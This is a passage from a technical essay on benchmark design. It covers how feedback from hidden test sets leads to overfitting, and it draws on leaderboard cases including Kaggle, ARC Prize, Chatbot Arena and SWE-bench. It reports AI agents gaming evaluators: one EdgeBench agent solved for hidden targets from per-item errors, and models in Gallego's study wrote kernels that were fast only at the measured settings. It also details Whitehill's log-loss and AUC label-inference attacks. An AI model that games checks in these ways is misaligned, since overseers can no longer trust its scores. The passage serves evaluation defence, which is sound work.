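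Larger margins further reduced false winners but also hid real progress. On three of the four benchmarks, the score gap when scores were broken down by category eventually rose again, because the published best had fallen behind the best system submitted. A developer would then be working from outdated results, and a user could pass over a better system.

### Does ordinary development run into this?

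Allouah and Duchi leave this question open. The reassuring evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet comes mostly from people trying to raise one score. One explanation for those results is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the best result, which limits what they learn much as the Ladder would. That protection weakens when a team can call its system the best at coding one month and the best at medicine the next. Finding out whether this matters in practice would require tracing which category results guided later models and checking whether the gains hold on fresh items.

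The closest evidence comes from *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which three AI agents chose training data to improve small language models in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science. After each of five rounds, the agent received the model's score in every domain and its individual answers, which is much more detail than a breakdown by category. The researchers then tested the models on questions that the agents had never seen or received scores on.

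The researchers picked the model with the best average feedback score from each run and compared it with the starting model on the unseen questions. Averaged over three starting models and five domains, Claude Code gained 2.3 points, Codex gained 0.6 and CheetahClaw lost 0.3. So detailed feedback didn't stop the best agent from making real progress. But the study had no group that received only an overall score, so it can't show how much of the agents' success or failure came from the breakdown. Its five rounds were also far fewer than the thousands of submissions in the attack.

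The results also show why a developer might need a breakdown by category. Claude Code's final models scored between 2.4 and 6.7 points lower in mathematics than their three starting points. For one starting point, an overall score would have shown only a large gain, because accuracy rose by 13.1 points in medicine and 12.1 in code while falling by 4.9 in mathematics.

### Choosing what to release

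An evaluator can use the counting bound to compare breakdowns by how far the final system's overall score could be from its true ability. The table shows this gap for each breakdown, assuming 1,000 items in five equal categories, 20 submissions and a 5% risk.

| What the developer receives | Bound on the overall score |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail overall, every time | 9 points |
| A breakdown rounded to 5 points after the first submission, then pass or fail overall | 13 points |
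| A breakdown rounded to 5 points, at most three times | 17 points |
| Pass or fail in each category, every time | 19 points |
| The exact overall score, every time | 27 points |
| An exact breakdown, every time | 52 points |

Releasing the breakdown only at the end suits users, who are comparing finished systems. Like releasing a final overall score, it doesn't weaken the evaluation if the developer makes no more submissions. The category scores are less certain than the overall score because each comes from only 200 items. After the developer has received 20 pass-or-fail results, the error bound that covers all five category scores is 22 points.

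A developer needs the breakdown earlier. If it has no similar data of its own, one rounded breakdown after the first submission is a reasonable compromise, because the developer still has time to act on it and the bound rises only from 9 to 13 points. A developer with plenty of its own data, like the agents that Bertran and colleagues tested, can look for weak categories in that data as often as it likes.

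The evaluator should also choose fewer and larger categories, based on the decisions users have to make. Merging ten categories of 50 items into three of about 167 cuts the standard error of each category's score from 6.5 to 3.5 points without adding any items. If users need all ten categories, the evaluator has to write more items. To tell a 10-point difference between two categories from chance, it needs about 160 items in each.

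Some users will still want their own weighting. The evaluator could publish two or three fixed ones, such as one for coding assistants and one for tutors, and apply the Ladder to each. It could also run a separate leaderboard for every category. In theory, separate leaderboards add much less error than free mixing, because the error from adaptive reuse reaches the √k rate only when there are about as many categories as submissions. This works only if the evaluator releases just the score that set the record, since anyone with the full breakdown can calculate every other weighting. However, the records for coding and mathematics may belong to different versions of a system, so a user can't add them together to find out how good either version is.

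## Deciding what to reveal about individual test items

Item-level results help engineers find faults, but releasing them for a whole test makes the statistical guarantee useless. Pass-or-fail marks on n items can produce 2ⁿ different reports. Even on a very long test, the counting bound on the error is at least 59 points, because each extra item doubles the number of possible reports.

An evaluator can avoid most of this loss by releasing everything about a few items and nothing about the rest. For example, it could give the developer 50 of its 1,000 items, chosen at random, and score the system on the other 950. At a score of 70%, the standard error would rise only from 1.45 to 1.49 percentage points, and the developer would learn nothing about which items remain. The choice must be random. If the evaluator released and removed 50 items that the system had failed, a score of 700 out of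 1,000 would become 700 out of 950, rising from 70% to 74%.

### How one answer shows up in the score

A developer who sees exact overall scores can also work out the result on each item by changing one answer at a time. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no items, and the developer first answers "yes" to all of them.

| Answers submitted | Exact score | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | 50% | Two of the correct answers are "yes" |
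| No, yes, yes, yes | 25% | The first answer is "yes" |
| Yes, no, yes, yes | 75% | The second answer is "no" |
| Yes, yes, no, yes | 75% | The third is "no", so the fourth must be "yes" |

The fifth submission can then score 100%.

Rounding makes it harder for developers to learn whether a single answer is correct, but doesn't prevent it. On 1,000 items, changing one answer moves the score by 0.1 points, and rounding to the nearest 2 points usually hides that change. But if the score is just below a rounding boundary, one more correct answer raises the reported score by 2 points. One-bit feedback with no margin is worse, because "better than the best so far" immediately confirms a single corrected answer. The Ladder with a 2-point margin would hide that correction.

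The developer has less control if it submits a system instead of a list of answers, because it doesn't know the questions. It could still make the system answer a small group of questions differently, such as those of a certain length, and see how the score changes.

### Metrics that reveal several answers at once

Each submission in the example revealed roughly one answer because every item counted equally. If the four items were worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, a single total would reveal all four results. A total of 9, for instance, would be possible only if the first and last answers were right and the other two were wrong.

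Log-loss, a metric for systems that give a probability to each possible answer, lets the developer choose such weights. The penalty on an item is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and the log-loss is the average penalty. If the system gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.11; at 1%, it is 4.6. The developer can therefore use the system's probabilities to set how much each possible answer would add to the total if it were correct.

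*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two test items, each with three possible answers, here called A, B and C. The developer assigns these answers probabilities of about 14%, 37% and 50% on the first item, and about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98% on the second. The table shows the log-loss for each combination of correct answers.

| | Second answer is A | Second answer is B | Second answer is C |
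|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First answer is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First answer is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine values differ, so one report reveals both answers. For example, a log-loss of 3.00 means the first answer is A and the second is B.

Whitehill used the method in the first stage of a 2017 Kaggle competition on cervical cancer screening. Contestants had to sort 512 test images into three classes and could make five submissions a day. Working out up to six labels per submission, he inferred all 512 labels in 98 rounds without training a system to look at the images. His perfect log-loss of 0.00000 placed him fourth out of 848. In the second stage, Kaggle added new images and based the final ranking on the full set. The original 512 made up a quarter of that set, and Whitehill fell to 225th.

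The attack depends on precise reports, because different combinations of answers produce similar losses. Whitehill proves that the largest possible gap between neighbouring losses shrinks exponentially with the number of answers the developer tries to infer at once. By his formula, if Kaggle had rounded the log-loss to two decimal places, he could have been sure of at most two answers per submission, so he would have needed at least 256 submissions, or 52 days instead of 20.

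AUC (area under the curve) is a common metric for systems that separate two classes, such as a filter that flags dangerous messages. It is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen dangerous message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Whitehill's earlier *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) shows that one AUC value can reveal every label on a tiny test. For example, if a system gives four items scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the evaluator reports an AUC of 0.75, the first and third items must be positive and the other two negative. A perfect AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three sets of labels fit it.

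The number of label sets that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with test size, so a single AUC report can't reveal every label on a larger test. It can still reveal some labels if the system is already very good. A developer who knows that a test has 55 positive and 45 negative items can deduce from an AUC of 0.985 that the 17 highest-scoring items are positive and the 7 lowest-scoring items are negative. The developer probably expected those labels, but can now train on them knowing they are correct.

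An evaluator that scores probabilities can record the exact metric privately and give returning developers only a coarse grade. It should also check submissions for strange probabilities. Whitehill's submissions gave hundreds of images exactly equal odds, which no ordinary system would do.

### An agent that solved for the hidden targets

Reporting the error on each item can reveal the answers even faster. If a developer predicts 3.0 and learns that the error is 0.4, the correct value must be 2.6 or 3.4, and a second prediction shows which. When each error is an average over several predicted numbers, the developer needs more submissions because each reported error provides only one equation.

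*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) is a benchmark of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours and can repeatedly submit their work to a hidden judge. During its construction, an AI agent exploited the judge's feedback on a task about fluid flow behind a cylinder. The judge returned the absolute error for each hidden case, and the agent treated these errors as equations and reconstructed the targets over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

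A different flaw affected a walking task, whose judge always used the same simulated episode. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged only about 12 over 100 others. Because the test had, in effect, a single item, reporting even the overall score revealed the result on that item.

After finding these problems, ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks. It combined or reduced feedback that could reveal hidden targets, limited submissions and made agents wait between them. It also began testing tasks with random variation over several hidden episodes. The cases show that an agent can exploit per-item errors, but *EdgeBench* describes them as findings from development and stress tests and doesn't count how often agents behaved this way.

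Detailed feedback also helped agents make what looks like real progress. On another *EdgeBench* task, an agent had to reproduce a published analysis of a gravitational wave. The judge scored parts of the analysis separately, and the scores showed that the motion of the wave's source was the weakest part. The agent worked on that part and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 within about an hour. But the task has only one target, so the score can't show whether the agent had learned to analyse such signals or had adjusted its program until the output matched that target.

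### Programs tuned to the settings they were measured on

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows what can happen when an agent sees detailed results for every test setting. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, for 10 tasks in scientific computing and 12 in cryptography. The evaluator measured each program at a few settings, typically three input sizes. It kept another setting, such as a new size, number system or data pattern, hidden until the end.

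A run lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the best program so far, along with its speed and correctness at every measured setting, and wrote a new version. The evaluator kept the new version if it scored higher. Nobody told the models to exploit the test, and the task descriptions required programs that worked at any setting.

Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a final program at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain did not carry over to the hidden setting. With so few runs, a rough 95% interval for that share is 20% to 44%. Because the hidden settings differed from the measured ones by design, these failures are closer to narrow repairs than to adaptive overfitting.

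Gallego describes four kinds of problem and separates them from cases where the hardware left no room for improvement. Speeds in the table are multiples of the starting program's speed.

| What happened | Programs | Example: measured settings | Example: hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program was fast at the measured settings and neglected others | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Code that the search never ran gave wrong answers | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong output |
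| The method suited the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| The program had special code for a hidden setting named in the task description | 4, all counted as successes | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| The hardware was already near its limit | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The first kind usually came from a simple branch in the code. GPT-5.5 wrote a fast method for one size of a signal-processing task and left a slow one for every other size. The program ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but less than a quarter as fast as the original on the hidden setting.

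Reading the code won't catch every case. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine so that it ran 2.1 times as fast in the measured mode. The hidden mode ran the same routine many more times at once, which overloaded the chip's fastest storage and cut the routine to a third of its original speed. The program had no branch for the measured mode, and the hidden mode never came up in the model's reasoning.

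Checking only for correct output wouldn't have caught these failures either, because eight of the nine neglectful programs gave correct answers at the hidden setting but ran more slowly than the model's starting program. An evaluator that uses fresh items to check a gain should therefore measure the same quantity that improved on the old ones.

The counts in the table are approximate. An AI auditor sorted the cases using fixed rules, and Gallego reviewed its decisions. A second AI auditor, which did not see the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Gallego ran each combination of task and model once, all on one type of chip. He then repeated three of Claude Opus 4.7's runs. One gain did not recur, and another recurred with the same weakness but a different cause in the code.

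The experiment also had no group that received only an overall score, so it can't show how much the detailed feedback contributed. Under Gallego's version of the counting bound, the evaluator would need about 530 settings to guarantee an error within 10 points over ten rounds of one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the feedback that the models received, but the tasks had about three each.

### When the description gives away the test

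Gallego accidentally named the hidden setting in three of the 12 cryptography task descriptions. In the main experiment, four of the final programs contained code written specifically for a hidden setting. All four passed, so the 30% failure rate leaves out some programs that were fitted to the test.

To test whether the descriptions were responsible, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once from the original descriptions and once from versions without the hidden setting. Four of the nine programs written from the original descriptions had special code for the hidden setting. All four cases disappeared with the edited descriptions.

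One other program did contain such code after the edit. In one task, GPT-5.5 had written fast code for a range of sizes, including the hidden size, which is a public standard. The program ran about as fast at the hidden size as at the measured ones, so this looks like good engineering. But it also shows that removing a setting from a description doesn't hide it if the developer can guess it from a short public list.

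The experiment gives much weaker evidence about performance. Seven of nine programs improved on the hidden setting when the description named it, and eight of nine improved when it didn't. Gallego argues that naming the setting hid a real weakness in one case, GPT-5.5's program for a lattice-cryptography task, but the other two models' results on that task moved in the opposite direction.

| Model | Speed with the hidden setting named | Speed with it removed |
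|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Each cell had only one run, so chance could explain any of these changes. The test is good evidence that the description caused models to write the special code, but not that it improved their results in general.

An evaluator can tell developers what their systems must handle without naming the hidden cases. For example, it could say that input sizes will range from 100 to 2,000, then choose sizes that are hard to guess. Gallego's hidden sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed programs that had fast code only for powers of two.

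A rule against special-case code is easy to evade. One task description banned hardcoding a setting, so the winning program read the setting at runtime and then used a fast method for the value being measured. Chen and colleagues had more success with a much clearer instruction that directly banned using test answers.

### Letting developers see the scorer

A scorer's source code may contain both the scoring rule and the test cases. Developers have a good reason to see the scoring rule, because they can use it to understand what the evaluator is measuring and to check for bugs. Seeing the test cases would mostly help them fit their systems to those cases.

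*Where Autonomy Belongs* tested the effect of access to both in the signal-processing experiment from the opening section. The experiment included the original cases, new cases of the same kinds, and cases with new kinds of signal and noise. The table shows the change for each system when it could read the scorer's code.

| System | Original cases | New cases of the same kinds | New kinds of case |
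|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL with one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL with four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

More than half of the average gain carried over to new cases of the same kinds, so the systems had learned more than the particular answers. But almost none of it carried over to different kinds of cases. An evaluator that checked only a fresh test set from the same source would have overestimated the benefit of the disclosure.

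The researchers built EvoTrias themselves and present its private scorer as one of its advantages. Their comparison exposed the rule and the cases together, so it can't show how the systems would have done if they had seen only the rule.

EvoTrias sensibly gives its agents the objective, the constraints, the meaning of each metric and the time limits, but keeps the scorer's code private. An outside evaluator could also publish the scoring code and a few practice cases if it stores the hidden cases separately. It should first test the code against deliberate attempts to cheat, because publication will show the developer exactly what the code doesn't check.

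### Faults that outsiders find by reading the items

If evaluators hide test items, outsiders can't check them for errors. A wrong answer key, an impossible task or a faulty scorer can then persist for years, and developers may waste months trying to fix systems that were right.

SWE-bench Verified shows that careful preparation doesn't remove this problem. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after people had checked its tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. OpenAI had also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. By comparison, the standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is only 1.8 points.

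OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It is harder and has 731 public tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were also broken. The tasks came from real software projects, and many were too strict, too vague or misleading for a model that saw only the task. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

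Reviewers need to see the items to find such faults. Someone who can read the task, the test and the rejected program can often tell whether the test accepts only one solution. OpenAI also sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in showing that its models' failures are the test's fault. Public items let other people check that claim.

But public items also make contamination easier. The SWE-bench tasks came from public software projects, so their solutions could be in models' training data. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

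Evaluators should be wary of audits that cover only failures. Suppose a system passes 70 of 100 items, and the scorer has wrongly failed six correct answers and wrongly passed six incorrect ones. The errors cancel, so 70% is the right score. If reviewers examine only the failures, they will raise the score to 76% and make it less accurate. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that o3 had trouble solving, an efficient way to find unfair tests that is poorly suited to finding lenient ones.

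### Retired items, a public sample or an outside reviewer

An evaluator has three main ways to let outsiders look for faults without exposing the whole live test.

| Remedy | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing retired items | Every old item, answer and result | Corrections come after the scores have been used |
| Publishing a random sample | The style of the items and common faults | Rare faults stay hidden |
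| Using a confidential reviewer | Any live item, including disputed failures | The developer has to trust the reviewer |

Retired items are the simplest to release because the evaluator won't score anyone on them again. Developers can see exactly what their systems did, and researchers can check the evaluator's earlier claims. If the evaluator finds a serious mistake, it can correct the old scores. Waiting until items are retired doesn't help a developer that has just lost a contract because of a wrong answer key, and it requires the evaluator to keep writing new items.

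A public sample of test items helps developers find formatting problems and ambiguous instructions before their first submission. It should include the answers, the scoring code and some marked responses, both passes and fails. The evaluator should draw the sample at random from the finished test and then remove those items from scoring. If it picks its best items instead, outsiders will think the whole test is better than it is.

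Even a small sample will contain common faults, but it can easily miss rare ones.

| Share of items with faults | Chance that 20 items include one | Chance that 50 items include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% |
| 30% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

If 30% of the tasks on a test are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, a random sample of 20 would contain about six broken tasks, though reviewers could miss them if they didn't look carefully. If a test has only a few wrong answer keys, a sample of 20 would often include none of them.

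A confidential reviewer can check for those rarer faults. The developer and evaluator agree on someone with the right expertise, who reads the live items and the system's responses but doesn't pass them on. To estimate the scorer's error rate, the reviewer should examine passes and failures chosen at random. If 8 of 100 marks are wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The developer can receive only the estimated rate, which reveals no more than one overall score rounded to a whole percentage. The evaluator should count it as another report.

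Appeals need more care, because a developer that asks the reviewer to check one failure after another and hears each verdict could learn about individual items. The reviewer can avoid this by collecting all the appeals, correcting every affected system's score and announcing only the final scores.

For a test that developers will use repeatedly, a reasonable default is for evaluators to publish a random sample of 20 to 50 items at the start, send disputes to a confidential reviewer, and release the remaining items once they are no longer in use. Until then, those items should stay private, along with their individual results and errors. A safety failure may justify an exception, because a developer who can't see a dangerous response may be unable to fix the problem.

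## Limiting submissions, checking for overfitting and replacing the test

An evaluator that wants to give detailed reports can give fewer of them by capping the number of submissions, making developers wait between them, or holding back every score until development ends. Suppose an AI agent builds new versions around the clock for 30 days, and the hidden test set has 1,000 items. The table gives the counting bound on the error in the final version's score, which the error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding.

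| Submissions allowed | Reports before the final version | Pass or fail each time | Exact score each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten minutes | 4,320 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| One a day | 30 | 11 points | 32 points |
| One a week | 4 | 6 points | 13 points |
| The final version only | 0 | 4 points | 4 points |

Disclosing an exact score every week weakens protection against overfitting about as much as disclosing a pass-or-fail result every day. The daily result is more useful to a developer who is trying many small changes. If the developer needs to know whether a large change was worth the resources it took, the weekly score is better.

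Waiting periods between submissions slow agents far more than people. A weekly limit doesn't slow a team that takes a week to train each version, but it removes nearly all of the agent's 4,320 attempts. The evaluator should also cap the total number of submissions, because a waiting period alone only delays the problem. Whitehill decoded all his Kaggle labels despite a daily limit.

A cap on submissions can punish developers for technical faults. In the contest described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (unrelated to ARC Prize), failed submissions didn't count against the cap for the first week, up to ten extra a day. This is safe when a program crashes before it reaches the hidden items. If it crashes only on certain items, the error message gives the developer information about them, just as a score would, so it's better to check first that submissions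 run on dummy items.

Scoring only the final version protects best against overfitting to the test, but it gives developers the least help, and without a practice set they may spend months improving the wrong thing.

### Ways round a cap

If each account is limited to ten submissions, a developer with ten accounts can make 100. Names don't help the evaluator much in detecting this. Singh and colleagues, for example, entered one model twice on Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers that the two entries were identical. An evaluator can instead look for entries that give almost the same answers on the hidden items, since it has every item-level result even if the developer doesn't.

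Sister models are harder to rule out because companies have good reasons to make them. A company may sell small, medium and large versions of a model, each with several settings for how long it reasons. If each version has its own submission cap, the company can use one version's results to improve the others. The evaluator should therefore set a single cap for the whole company and its contractors, as with the Ladder, and divide it among the versions.

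Developers can also learn from one another's results without breaking any rule. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code to be eligible for prizes, and the team that won in 2025 built its entry on the 2024 winner's. After the first milestone of a 2026 contest, ARC Prize (2026) encouraged newcomers to copy an existing submission and improve it. This speeds up research, but a newcomer who copies a high-scoring program also inherits any tuning to the hidden test items that raised its score. Capping each team's submissions can't prevent this, so the evaluator has to limit the total number of score reports on the test set or replace the set.

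### ARC Prize's 10,000 scores

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first benchmark, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the contestant's program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, with a live leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that contestants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on those tasks, far more than the number at which the counting bound stops guaranteeing anything. The estimate is rough, since the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams, though some entries presumably failed to run.

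Chollet and colleagues describe a risk of overfitting but don't measure how much occurred, though their published figures allow a rough check. In mid-2024, ARC Prize added another 100 hidden tasks, which the Kaggle leaderboard didn't use. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2020 winner, which had scored 20% on the old private tasks, scored 17.0% on the new ones. The 2024 winner scored 53.5% on the old tasks and 56.0% on the new ones. The standard errors of these gaps are about 5 and 7 points, so the check gives no sign of overfitting but could easily have missed 10 points of it.

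ARC Prize changed the design anyway. For the second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, it divided the hidden tasks into two sets of 120.

| Tasks | Who can see them | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice |
| Semi-private (120) | ARC Prize, and companies whose servers process the tasks | Live contest standings and tests of commercial models |
| Private (120) | A few trusted people | Final contest ranking |

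In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize reported private scores once, after the contest closed. Overfitting to the semi-private set across the 15,154 entries would therefore not have affected the final ranking. However, splitting the tasks into two sets made each score less precise. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 4.6 points on 120 tasks, compared with 3.2 points on all 240.

The 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* keep this arrangement, using semi-private scores for the live standings and private scores to choose the winners. That year is also the benchmark's last as an official Kaggle contest. In every track, ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, so a team can't keep its program secret after seeing a poor score.

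Scoring once per contest protects against overfitting less than scoring once in the life of a test. If the 2026 contest uses the same 120 private tasks as the 2025 one, entrants can start from published programs whose private scores they already know. They learn far less from a handful of scores than they would from 10,000, but they still learn something about the test.

The newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games. The same rule on publishing solutions applies, and entrants have no internet access during scoring. ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones, and one prizewinning entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Entrants therefore have more reason to rely on hidden-set scores than they would if the public games closely matched the hidden ones.

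Commercial models go through a separate process. ARC Prize tells companies not to treat its evaluations as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback, but its policy doesn't limit the number of submissions. ARC Prize relies on agreements that companies won't keep the tasks, and on a new benchmark version roughly every year.

ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks over time. Because developers can train on the public tasks, ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap between the two scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have been exposed too. But the gap will also narrow if systems get better at unfamiliar tasks or if both scores approach 100%.

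### Publishing only the best variant

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which results they see. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies test models privately and withdraw any they didn't want to release. Besides Meta's 27 variants on the main leaderboard, the researchers counted 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. They counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

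The size of the advantage is in dispute. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated that testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, fading as new votes arrive.

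We can use the rating formula to check the part due to luck. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes. After n votes against an evenly matched opponent, the standard error of a model's rating is about 347/√n points, assuming there are no ties and the opponent's rating is exact. The table shows how far the highest-scoring of several identical variants should rise above their true rating.

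| Votes for each variant | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 points | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 5 points | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

So LMArena's figure is about right for the gain from luck alone. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants, and new voters would then mostly agree with the old ones. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model that scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

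LMArena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit, and it is one for readers who want to know which model Arena's visitors prefer. But if the winning variant has learned to please those visitors, its rank misleads readers who take it as a measure of general ability. New votes won't correct this, because new visitors have the same tastes. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference.

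Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on the number of variants tested at once, such as three. For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena instead promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Its September policy (LMArena, 2025) dropped both thresholds and applied the mark to any model tested before release, until "enough" fresh votes had come in.

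By April 2026, Arena had added a safeguard against swapping models to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A company whose model joins the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena's latest rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep that requirement and bar companies from stopping a public model's test once it has begun. The central recommendation has not become policy, because companies may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them.

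Fresh votes also remove luck more slowly if the leaderboard keeps the old ones. If luck raised a score by 11 points over 3,000 early votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes still leaves about 7 of those points. An evaluator can avoid this by discarding every result used to choose the winner and scoring that version again.

### Scoring the same system on fresh items

The evaluator can use the same idea to test for overfitting by scoring one system on reused and fresh items and checking whether the gap between the two scores is larger than chance would produce.

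1. Freeze the system, its settings and the scorer.
2. Draw fresh items from the same source as the reused ones.
3. Score both sets under the same conditions.
4. Subtract the fresh score from the reused score.
5. Divide the gap by its standard error, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the score and n the number of items in each set.

Suppose a system scores 80% on 1,000 reused items and 75% on 1,000 fresh ones. The gap has a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 8.7 points. Chance is unlikely to explain it, but the evaluator still can't tell whether the problem is trivial or serious.

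The evaluator should choose the number of items before running the test. The usual target is 80% power, which means that the test will detect a gap of the chosen size four times out of five. At the usual 95% confidence level, each set needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/δ²

items, where δ is the gap. For a 5-point gap at 80% accuracy, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 1,000.

| Gap to detect at 80% accuracy | Items in each set |
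|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,300 |
| 3 points | 2,800 |
| 5 points | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 250 |

The formula uses 80% accuracy for both sets. Allowing for the slightly larger random variation at 75% raises the third row to about 1,100. An evaluator that looks only for a drop needs about 800. All these numbers assume independent items.

Fresh items can't make up for a small reused set, because the reused score has its own sampling error. Even with unlimited fresh items, the smallest gap the evaluator could reliably detect is about 5 points with 500 reused items and 11 points with 100.

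Evaluators with small tests therefore often can't prove overfitting, but they may not need to. The score on fresh items is free of adaptive overfitting, so they can publish it, with its error bar, in place of the old one. With 200 fresh items, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. Evaluators who can't get many fresh items can also try the compression check that Bertran and colleagues used, but it requires access to the developer's method.

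### When the new items are harder

If fresh test items are harder than the old ones, lower scores on them can look like overfitting, as the 2024 ARC Prize results illustrate. At the time, ARC Prize treated a score as overfit if the public and semi-private results differed by more than 10 points.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
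| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7.0 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3.0 |

The first system exceeded the limit. The other four scored 3.5 points lower on average on the semi-private tasks, so some of the first system's gap is probably because those tasks are harder. Subtracting those 3.5 points leaves about 12, roughly two standard errors before allowing for uncertainty in the comparison systems. The remaining gap could come from tuning or from training on the public tasks, which the contest allowed.

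Older systems make better controls if their developers finished them before the evaluator released any scores on the reused items. Suppose a new system scores 80% on the reused items and 72% on new ones, while one of these older systems scores 76% and 71%. The evaluator would attribute 5 of the 8 points to the new items being harder and treat the other 3 as possible overfitting.

A control can even make the test more precise, because unusually easy items raise both systems' scores and so have less effect on the difference between them. The number of items needed depends on how often one system is right and the other wrong. Detecting 5 points of overfitting takes about 630 items in each set if this happens on 10% of items, and about 1,260 if it happens on 20%.

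The control should be about as capable as the system suspected of overfitting. A weaker system may lose more or fewer points than a stronger one on the same harder items, as the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test showed. With several controls that have different scores, the evaluator can estimate the expected drop at each level of ability. The evaluator should also check that no control has since been trained on the reused items, for instance through an unannounced update by the company that hosts it.

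Testing conditions can also create a gap. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a system that scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land attributes the gap partly to a privacy setting that disabled the system's tools and to an unreliable connection during the official run. ARC Prize now accepts ARC-AGI-2 scores from independent developers only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other, so this system's 3.2-point gap would be slightly too large.

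That limit is too strict for a test of this size. A score of 73% on 120 tasks has a standard error of 4.1 points. Even if the public score contained no error, a system with no overfitting would score outside the 3-point band nearly half the time.

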